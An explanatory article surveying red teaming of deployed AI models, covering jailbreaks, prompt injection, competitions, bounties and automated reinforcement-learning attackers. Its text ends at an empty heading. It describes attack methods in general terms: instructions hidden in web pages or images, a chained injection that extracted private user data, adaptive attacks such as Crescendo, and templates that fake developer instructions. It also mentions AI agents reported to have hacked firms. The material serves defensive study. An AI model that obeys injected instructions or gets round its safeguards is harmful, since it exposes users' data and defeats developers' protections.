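# Red teaming of deployed AI models: human and automated attacks, and how soon new releases are broken

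## What is red teaming of a deployed AI model?

Red teaming means attacking a system, in the interest of its owner or the public, to find its failures before they cause harm. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer written requests) or a product built around one, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Red teamers try to get the target to do things its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a weapon or leaking someone's private data. The developer then knows where the weaknesses are and may be able to fix them.

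OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes red teaming as a structured search, by people or other AI systems, for the risks that a new system might pose. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That definition also includes threats against infrastructure. Both definitions are broad enough to include one expert typing into a chat window for an afternoon or a program that sends thousands of requests overnight.

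### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using the term formally as early as the 1960s.

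Computer security specialists adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. Security experts also do penetration testing, which means looking for vulnerabilities in a computer system. A red team starts by imagining an adversary, then asks what that adversary would want and where the system would fail.

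OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, but Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out that November. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The term's meaning also widened beyond the security team's concern with intruders. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that in generative AI, it increasingly also means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers.

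Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost the military practice of questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. AI companies mostly test products they have already built. The researchers want red teams to start much earlier, by asking whether a product needs AI at all. They also say that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the larger system in which people use it. This matters to anyone reading a red-team result, because a model and a product can fail in different places.

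### The layers of a deployed system

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Its users interact with the deployed system, which combines the model with its instructions, filters, tools and account checks. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use.

Suppose a garden shop runs a chat assistant on a model it rents from an AI company, and a customer asks it which weedkillers are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to cause harm.

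The request comes from an account. The AI company or the shop can check whether the account belongs to a real person and whether its earlier requests looked suspicious, and can ban the user. A ban stops a known abuser only until that person opens another account.

Next, the shop's software puts its own text, which developers call the system prompt, in front of the customer's question. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for makers of general-purpose AI, defines a system prompt as the instructions and context that a model receives before a user's conversation begins. The shop's system prompt might tell the assistant to stick to gardening and to add safety advice. But it reaches the model as text, just as the customer's question does, and the model may follow the customer instead. The system prompt may also not cover the customer's question because the shop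 didn't anticipate it.

A classifier, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers, may now screen a question before it reaches the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, describes two gaps in this monitoring. Developers may design a classifier for one category of request, such as biological misuse, and leave other categories much less protected. And if the classifier is less capable than the model, an attacker may be able to converse with the model in a language or encoding that the classifier cannot process.

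The next part is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This training can fail in two ways. The model may answer a harmful question that is disguised, or it may refuse a harmless one that sounds harmful. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming research, calls needless refusal "overkill". Its example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

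If the assistant has tools for searching the web or placing orders, the model may use them before it answers. After a search, the model's input includes the results as well as the customer's question, and nobody at the shop has vetted those results.

Another classifier may check the answer before the customer sees it. It can judge only the text, and a warning about weedkillers that keeps most readers safe can also help someone who wants to cause harm.

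An attack has to get past every layer in its way, so a trick that works on the bare model may fail against the product because a classifier catches the answer. A model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may also misbehave once its owner connects it to email. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between models' scores on a standard capability test and how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them (R² = 0.097, where 1 would mean that capability fully predicted robustness). The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them.

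Model names add to the confusion because one "model", in the European Commission's glossary, can have many versions with different tools and safeguards. A headline that a named model "has fallen" means little until the reader knows which version the attacker faced and which tools and safeguards it had.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a theatre's chat assistant might know the plots of its crime plays and have instructions never to name the murderer. It refuses when a visitor asks directly, but names the murderer when the visitor then presents the same question as part of a game.

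A universal jailbreak is one that works across many different forbidden requests. Developers worry more about these because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question. The UK AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. This is a strong result, but it comes from specialists, and it doesn't show how much effort each jailbreak took.

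In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare restaurants near a theatre. One owner has added a line to the restaurant's web page, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI system to rank that restaurant first. The assistant follows the instruction, and the user gets a misleading comparison. The user has done nothing unusual and is the victim of the attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

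Lin and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The cause is similar, because a language model receives instructions and information through the same channel. Their examples of damage include a wrong summary and, worse, a model that sends sensitive information to an attacker's web address. Some writers also use "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in directly, and call the hidden kind "indirect". The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software.

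### Who attacks, when, and with what access

Developers attack their own systems first, using staff and invited outside experts. Some companies contract the work to other firms. Two interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) worked at such firms and described the job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. Another interviewee compared red teams to security guards.

Governments now red team AI models too. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. When it tests safeguards, its staff pose as attackers, in partnership with the companies concerned. Academic research on red teaming has also grown quickly. Lin and colleagues chart two papers on the subject for January 2023 and 57 for February 2024.

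Hobbyists look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or to build a reputation. A hobbyist who publishes a working jailbreak is a borderline case of red teaming, because the developer learns about the vulnerability but so does everyone else. Criminals use many of the same techniques, but their attacks are not red teaming because they aim to cause harm. Their methods are often cruder than those in academic papers, according to earlier research cited by Majumdar and colleagues. A safeguard that fails against a sophisticated attack in a laboratory may therefore still stop most of the people who try to get past it in practice.

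Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix problems. How much outside testers contribute depends on the terms they work under. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one developer's arrangement. The outside testers chose their own methods, and the company did not log what they typed, but the company's own experts, rather than the testers, rated how harmful the outputs were.

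Once a model is released, anyone can try to attack it. The exploitation window is the calendar time from release until someone publicly shows a successful attack. The company can also change the system at any time, for example by retraining a classifier or rewriting the system prompt. A red-team exercise therefore captures the risks of one moment, which OpenAI lists among the method's limits.

Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can reach. A tester with black-box access has the same access as any user and learns only from the replies. Testers can also develop an attack on another model and see whether it works on the target. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as whether the classifier flagged each request. This helps a great deal, because a tester who knows which layer stopped an attempt knows what to change. A tester with white-box access can see the model's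 weights (its internal parameters) and perhaps its training data.

Anyone has that last kind of access to an open-weight model, one whose parameters people can download, run and alter. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can switch off any monitoring around it. The developer also cannot patch a weakness in copies that are already on other people's machines. Breaking an open-weight model on the day of its release is therefore a much smaller feat than breaking one that runs on a company's own servers that quickly.

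### Benchmarks and capability tests

People often confuse two other kinds of test with red teaming. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of requests that testers put to every system in the same way. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has built a benchmark for jailbreaks. This benchmark first measures how often a system gives acceptable answers to plain requests, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures again. The difference is the system's "Resilience Gap". A system that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time without attacks and 75% under attack would have a gap of 20 percentage points.

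A fixed set of attacks makes it possible to compare systems, which a red team's findings rarely allow. But the set does not adapt, whereas a red teamer reads each refusal, changes approach and looks for attacks that nobody has listed yet. A good result on a fixed set therefore shows that a system withstands known attacks, but is weak evidence about new ones. Reports of both kinds of test give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded or of goals that were achieved, and its meaning depends on which kind of test produced it. The two are also used together, as when OpenAI turns its red teamers' findings into automated tests that it can repeat on later models.

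Capability tests measure what a model could do without its safeguards. A refusal can hide a model's ability to answer a question about viruses, so testers prefer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European code, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, calls for developers to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most such evaluations.

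Neither test can replace the other. OpenAI points out that testing an early model without safeguards helps to assess new risks but does not reveal gaps in the safeguards planned for release. A jailbreak shows that a model complied, but the UK AI Security Institute cautions, about its own results, that the answer may still be wrong or useless to a beginner. Serious harm requires both a capable model and a failed safeguard. Researchers measure how much a model helps people through human uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who don't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies as separate examples of the evaluations that the European code calls for.

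### Legal duties to test

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under *Recital 114*, as published by the European Commission, providers should do this in particular before they first put a model on the market, using internal or independent testers. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. EU lawmakers postponed the act's rules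 for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead. In early December 2026 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Formal probes could open that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

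Article 55 sets no pass mark, such as a number of hours that a system must withstand. The code of practice adds some detail. Companies that sign it promise to test their safeguards under "adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking. They also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can find nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The UK's cyber security code is also voluntary, and the UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. The US government has rescinded a federal order that required developers to share the results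 of their red-team safety tests with it.

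## What do human red teamers do, and what have they found?

Human red teamers first decide which harms to look for and who might plausibly cause them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team makes these choices. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its members start with the damage a product could do and work backwards to the attacks that would cause it. A language model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where a failure would matter much more.

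Testers can also narrow the search by considering the model's abilities. A large model can often decode instructions that a small one cannot, so trying encoded attacks on the small model would probably waste time.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker a company has in mind. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers safeguards meant to stop AI from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected that an attacker without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that unlocks one answer would be little use to them, so the company asked its testers for universal jailbreaks. This exercise could miss the danger if one short conversation can give someone a workable plan. Anthropic thinks this is less likely but says it isn't sure.

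Microsoft's testers play not only attackers but also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

### From recruitment to retest

OpenAI staff set the first testing priorities, which outside testers then refine or widen. The company recruits testers whose knowledge fits those priorities, including natural scientists, cybersecurity specialists, and people who know a region's politics or speak its languages. It gives them a description of the model and its safeguards, instructions for documenting what they find, and access through either the ordinary chat product or an API, which lets a tester's own software send requests to the model.

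The probing is often simple. In one Microsoft operation, testers attacked a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the testers put the instructions on a picture instead.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods like this often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack calculates which changes to an input will push the model towards the answer the attacker wants. It needs a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most companies don't give. They also point out that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the text strings gradient-based attacks produce.

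Testers can also combine several simple steps. In another operation, Microsoft's team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the product write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand. Someone who tested only the model, without the software around it, would not have found this attack.

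A finding helps the developer only if someone can reproduce it. Microsoft's team therefore records the system, the kind of person the tester was playing, the steps of the attack, the weakness it exploited and the attack's likely effect. OpenAI asks outside testers to submit a full record of each attack.

The next step is to rate how serious each finding is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, describes one procedure. OpenAI first measures how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks any, OpenAI checks how much it degrades the model's abilities. For cybersecurity, OpenAI screens jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and then uses the full test to help set the severity rating.

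Such ratings depend on where the developer draws the line, which is hard to place in computer security. Professional testers break into systems and steal passwords just as criminals do, but with their clients' permission. In its rules for the model Fable 5, Anthropic concludes that only context separates the two. It chose to block this kind of work for ordinary users until it can better tell who is asking.

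Finally, the red team reports its findings and others fix them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and budget to address them. The testers then attack again, because a fix may fail or create a new problem. Microsoft repeated this cycle several times on its Phi-3 language models. OpenAI also replayed old attacks on GPT-6 Astra, and none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

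### Hired experts

A developer can share more with a few people under contract than with the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes how four private red-teaming organisations tested that family of models for more than a month, starting on 3 June. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology, using both expert manual work and automated methods. To qualify, an attack had to produce forbidden output on several different examples, which OpenAI graded against written criteria. OpenAI then tried the qualifying attacks on longer tasks, because it most wanted to block attacks that let a model work through many steps on its own.

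OpenAI gave the testers grey-box access that it called unprecedented. They used a special API that behaved like the product but also showed them the classifiers' labels for each attempt and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer. Real attackers see neither the labels nor the reasoning. All four organisations had worked with OpenAI before, so they already knew its rules and safeguards and could build on attacks from earlier releases.

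OpenAI revised the safeguards as reports came in and says it had dealt with every finding before launch. This is good evidence that the testing improved the product, but much weaker evidence that few jailbreaks were left, since the UK AI Security Institute, testing separately, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round and expected to find more. OpenAI does not report how many people took part in the private testing, how many hours they worked or how many jailbreaks they found, so outsiders cannot work out how hard the system was to break.

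Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. They again had grey-box access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This was a better result than GPT-5.6's, and OpenAI had trained Astra more heavily to resist jailbreaks, but the two exercises used different criteria for counting a jailbreak. For Astra, an attack had to unlock forbidden help while preserving the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI's own automated searches found further jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and the company then took measures against them.

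Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later that month, similarly states that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This statement also doesn't rule out less serious ones. Anthropic temporarily set the model's cyber safeguards to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its classifiers block.

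### Open competitions

Attackers in a competition lack inside access, but there are many more of them. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), this was the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time.

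Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight companies. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools to carry out tasks, but the organisers simulated the tools so that no attack could do real damage. In one of the 44 scenarios, an attacker tried to get an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the organisers added new targets every week.

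A $171,800 prize fund rewarded people for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a target. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, which people could appeal to human experts.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every type of forbidden behaviour the organisers had set. Prompt injections hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat. (These percentages count sessions, so they can't be compared with the figure of one in 29 attempts.) The gap was widest when attackers wanted an agent to take a forbidden action with its tools:

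| What the attacker wanted | Typed into the chat | Hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

Agents therefore seem most vulnerable to attacks through the web pages, emails and files they read for their users. A company that tests its agent only by chatting with it will greatly underestimate the risk.

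The 1.8 million attempts contained far fewer distinct ideas, because participants reused whatever worked, and prizes for quantity gave them a reason to. Many attacks imitated the developer's own instructions, faked the model's reasoning or pretended that a new session had begun. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

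Repetition shows which weaknesses different products share. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same company often failed in similar ways. A team hired to test one product could not have discovered this. The organisers later built a benchmark from 4,700 of the attacks, which also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

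Competitions are less reliable for ranking models. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had time to practise on the other models, and the organisers warn that this may have raised its attack success rate.

Anthropic's public challenge earlier in 2025 measured effort more directly. The company protected a model with classifiers and asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An answer passed if it covered enough of the points on a list. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on this kind of safeguard, also have the judge check that an answer uses technical terms correctly and offers concrete steps. Participants got feedback from the grader and could keep trying.

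Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four worked for at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their jailbreaks also did not carry over easily from one question to the next. Even after seven answers, the last question took at least three more hours, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader on what was missing, which a real attacker would not have.

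On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers scored lower than answers from a model without safeguards (on the fifth question, for example, 5.1 points against 8.6). Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, but adds that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to look for a better answer.

The fifty-hour figure is useful because few exercises produce one, but it is an average of four people, and one more winner could have changed it considerably. Anthropic warns that it later used different classifiers in its products. These were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat than the ones in the challenge.

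In an earlier test, Anthropic invited 405 red teamers, who spent more than 3,000 hours in total on another version of the classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the questions. If all 405 took part equally, each spent about seven and a half hours, while the quickest winner of the public challenge needed more than four times as long. Some of the invited testers might have succeeded with more time, so this result isn't necessarily stronger than that of the public challenge.

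### Bounties

A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a particular kind of failure. It lets testing continue after a competition ends, as developers change their systems and attackers learn. Anthropic's bounty, as the company described it in May 2025, paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours for a top-rated jailbreak would make $520 an hour.

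Jailbreak bounties can pay well, but only for those who succeed. Someone who works for 50 hours and finds nothing may not tell anybody, so developers can count successes more easily than the effort spent on failed attempts. A month with few reports may mean that the safeguards are strong, that the best attackers are busy, or that somebody else is paying more for jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore planned to monitor black markets and track how many people were actively testing. It would consider raising its rewards if jailbreaks turned out to be worth more elsewhere.

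In April 2026, OpenAI announced a bounty alongside GPT-5.5 that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, with smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) welcomed the bounty as an answer to an older complaint. In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* had argued that companies and regulators who present red teaming as a cure for every risk come close to "security theater", partly because nobody agrees on what the term covers. A bounty with a fixed winning condition is clearer than a statement that experts have tested a model. But OpenAI's rules also put every prompt, answer and finding under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn the results.

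Developers combine these arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, helped to organise the red teaming. Government institutes in the UK and the US and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

### What people do well

Microsoft's red team relies heavily on its own automated tool, PyRIT, but still wants people to choose the risks, design attacks on whole products and define new kinds of harm. For example, its testers wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams by itself, which no benchmark would have tested before someone thought of it. They jailbroke a model, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken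 conversation and try to scam the listener.

Human red teamers also find problems that have nothing to do with the model. Microsoft's testers found an outdated software component in a product that processes video with AI. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file and perhaps reached the company's internal systems. The product team fixed this old type of flaw in the usual way, by updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

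Red teamers often find it harder to judge a model's answers than to get them. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that an AI judge works well for simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech. They trust it less in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and have asked specialists to assess answers that neither the team nor a model could evaluate. OpenAI expects judging to get harder as models improve, because testers will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

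Some judgements depend on how a reply would affect a particular person. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving, depressed or thinking of harming themselves, in conversations of many turns. Psychologists, sociologists and medical experts are helping the company write guidelines on which replies are acceptable and which are risky.

Language and culture matter as well. Microsoft used only English to train its Phi-3.5 models to refuse harmful requests, and found that the refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three languages have a lot of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with less. People in different countries also disagree about what is harmful, and translating an English test does not account for that.

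### What it costs

Manual testing is slow, so samples are small. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers requested pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning their sex. They ran each request 50 times and labelled every picture themselves. This is enough to reveal a strong bias in a few scenes, but testers could not cover thousands of scenes this way.

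The findings are also hard to repeat. Engineers can usually reproduce a traditional software flaw, explain it and agree on how serious it is. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a tester who gets one harmful answer often doesn't know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked or which similar prompts would work too. Two reasonable people may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful. This is one reason the researchers doubt that anyone will ever fully secure these systems. They borrow a more modest goal from computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

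Red teaming can create dangers of its own. OpenAI warns that a tester who discovers a new jailbreak has produced something a criminal could use, so companies have to control who sees it. The work can also harm testers, who may have to read and look at a lot of disturbing material to judge it. Bullwinkel and colleagues want every red team to let its members step away when they need to and to provide mental health support.

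## How does automated red teaming work?

Automated red teaming uses software to write attacks, send them and judge the replies. The software takes over repetitive work such as labelling pictures, which Microsoft's testers did themselves and which limited them to checking only a few scenes for gender bias.

Most automated methods run in a loop. Testers start with a goal, the failure they are looking for. An attacker, often a language model, proposes an input that might cause this failure. The target, the system under test, replies. A judge then scores the reply against the goal, and the attacker uses the score to guide its next attempt.

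### One cycle with a harmless goal

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give a harmless example of a prompt injection test, where the goal is to make an assistant urge its user to exercise every day. The user hasn't asked for fitness advice, so an assistant that gives it has probably followed someone else's instructions.

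Suppose a user asks for a museum's opening hours and the assistant looks them up on the museum's web page. The attacker controls one line of that page. On its first attempt, the attacker uses that line to make a plain request that the assistant recommend exercise. The assistant gives the opening hours and ignores the request.

The judge, another language model, gets the reply and a yes-or-no question, "Does this text urge daily exercise?" It puts the probability of "yes" near zero, which becomes the attacker's score. The attacker rewords the line and tries again. If the assistant then gives the opening hours and recommends a walk every morning, the score rises to nearly one, and the software saves the attack for developers to study.

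Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also had a language model invent the goals and write a matching question for each. They needed separate questions because a general detector of offensive text would not flag advice to exercise. They used an attacker model without refusal training, since such training might make it refuse to write attacks.

Automated red teaming depends heavily on the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. An attacker that learns from a faulty judge may get better at triggering the judge's errors instead of breaking the target.

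### What the attacker searches and learns from

The simplest automated test replays known attacks. A program sends the target a fixed list of attacks and records which still work, without adapting to the target's replies. Developers can use this to check, with little effort, that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous family. On high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI points out that the older models were bound to do badly because the prompts were designed to beat them. Astra could also have learned to recognise one attacker's style, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra.

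Optimisation-based search, which includes gradient-based attacks, uses calculation to find new attack text. Gradient-based attacks usually need access to the target's parameters. The calculation is only approximate, because a program can replace a word but can't change it slightly. The resulting text often looks like nonsense, so Beutel and colleagues, who wanted attacks that a real person might write, didn't use these methods. Attack strings found on open models have sometimes worked on commercial ones too, so keeping a model's parameters secret is only a partial defence.

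Some optimisation methods don't need access to the model's internals. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an evolutionary search in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their program starts with varied prompts, makes altered copies, and keeps only the copies that expose a weakness more clearly or add something new.

A language model can also act as the attacker without any special training. It reads the target's reply, revises its attack and tries again. The reply may contain more information than a score would, for instance which part of a request led to the refusal. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) summarises several well-known versions. PAIR refines an attack repeatedly, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning explores several branches and drops the unpromising ones. Crescendo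 begins with an innocent conversation and moves gradually towards the forbidden request. All of these need only the access that ordinary customers have.

Automated attacks on recent models seem to work much better when they adapt to the target's replies. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, and fixed disguises, which hide a request in the same way whatever the target replies, almost never worked. A later version of the study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five judge models to agree that an attack had worked, whereas the first version required a majority of three.

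Finally, developers can train an attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. This training changes the attacker's parameters, so it keeps its improvements for later exercises. An untrained attacker may improve during one exercise, but it begins the next no more skilled than before. The training is expensive, but the developer can then use the attacker on many targets.

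### Why attackers repeat themselves

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed both the promise of this training and its main problem. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the attacker and wrote questions to start a conversation. A smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

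Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, giving the researchers 18,444 failures without anyone writing a question by hand. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, and the most successful version got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot often gave offensive answers when asked what it would do if it were invisible.

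Rewarding an automated attacker only for success favours repeating its best attack. Suppose one question works 90% of the time, and twenty others, which exploit different weaknesses, each work 80% of the time. An attacker that always asks the best question succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while one that uses all 21 equally succeeds in about 80%. The first attacker therefore earns more reward, although the developer would learn much more from the second.

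Perez and colleagues had expected this and penalised the attacker for moving too far from its original way of writing. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but reduced the success rate. Other researchers gave attackers a bonus for prompts that differed from their earlier ones. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), such bonuses increase variety at first, but the effect fades as training continues. In 2024, OpenAI described the field as choosing between attackers that repeated known strategies and attackers that produced new ones that didn't work.

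Beutel and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by first collecting a wide range of goals, then training an attacker to achieve them. The attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward if a new attempt differed from the previous ones. The researchers also found that an attacker could use one trick on many subjects, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column each time, so one version of their reward ignored the subject of an attack and compared only its style.

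The reward was the product of its parts, so an attacker could not make up for a very low score on one part with a high score on another. An attack that scored 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference would get 0.09 from those two parts, while one that scored 0.6 on both would get 0.36.

The researchers tested their attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attempts at each goal. In the table, a higher variety score means the attacks were less alike.

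| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success | 96% | 0.02 |
| Added bonus for novelty (earlier method) | 69% | 0.08 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 |
| Separate goals and a reward for differing from past attempts | 86% | 0.15 |

The last attacker's success rate was ten percentage points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. The variety score is only a rough measure, though. Attacks from the earlier novelty method scored higher than those from the attacker trained only for success, but Beutel and colleagues thought they still looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Results also differed considerably between training runs.

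A bigger problem is that the success column counts any attempt where OpenAI's moderation software flagged the reply as unsafe, whether or not the reply did what the goal asked. When the researchers checked replies against the specific goals, the attacker with separate goals succeeded 15% of the time and the one in the last row only 3%. The last-row attacker had mostly learned to get any unsafe reply, rather than the specific one it was supposed to get. The method worked better for prompt injection, where the specific goal was the only test of success and the trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts.

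Wei and colleagues deal with repetition by requiring the whole collection of attacks to be varied enough and to expose a weakness in each of six categories, including data theft and tool misuse. Their program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A template-based method found 18 with the same number of queries, and AdvPrompter, another automated attacker, found 23. When the researchers removed the variety requirement, their program ended up reusing the same few templates.

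### Training attacker and defender together

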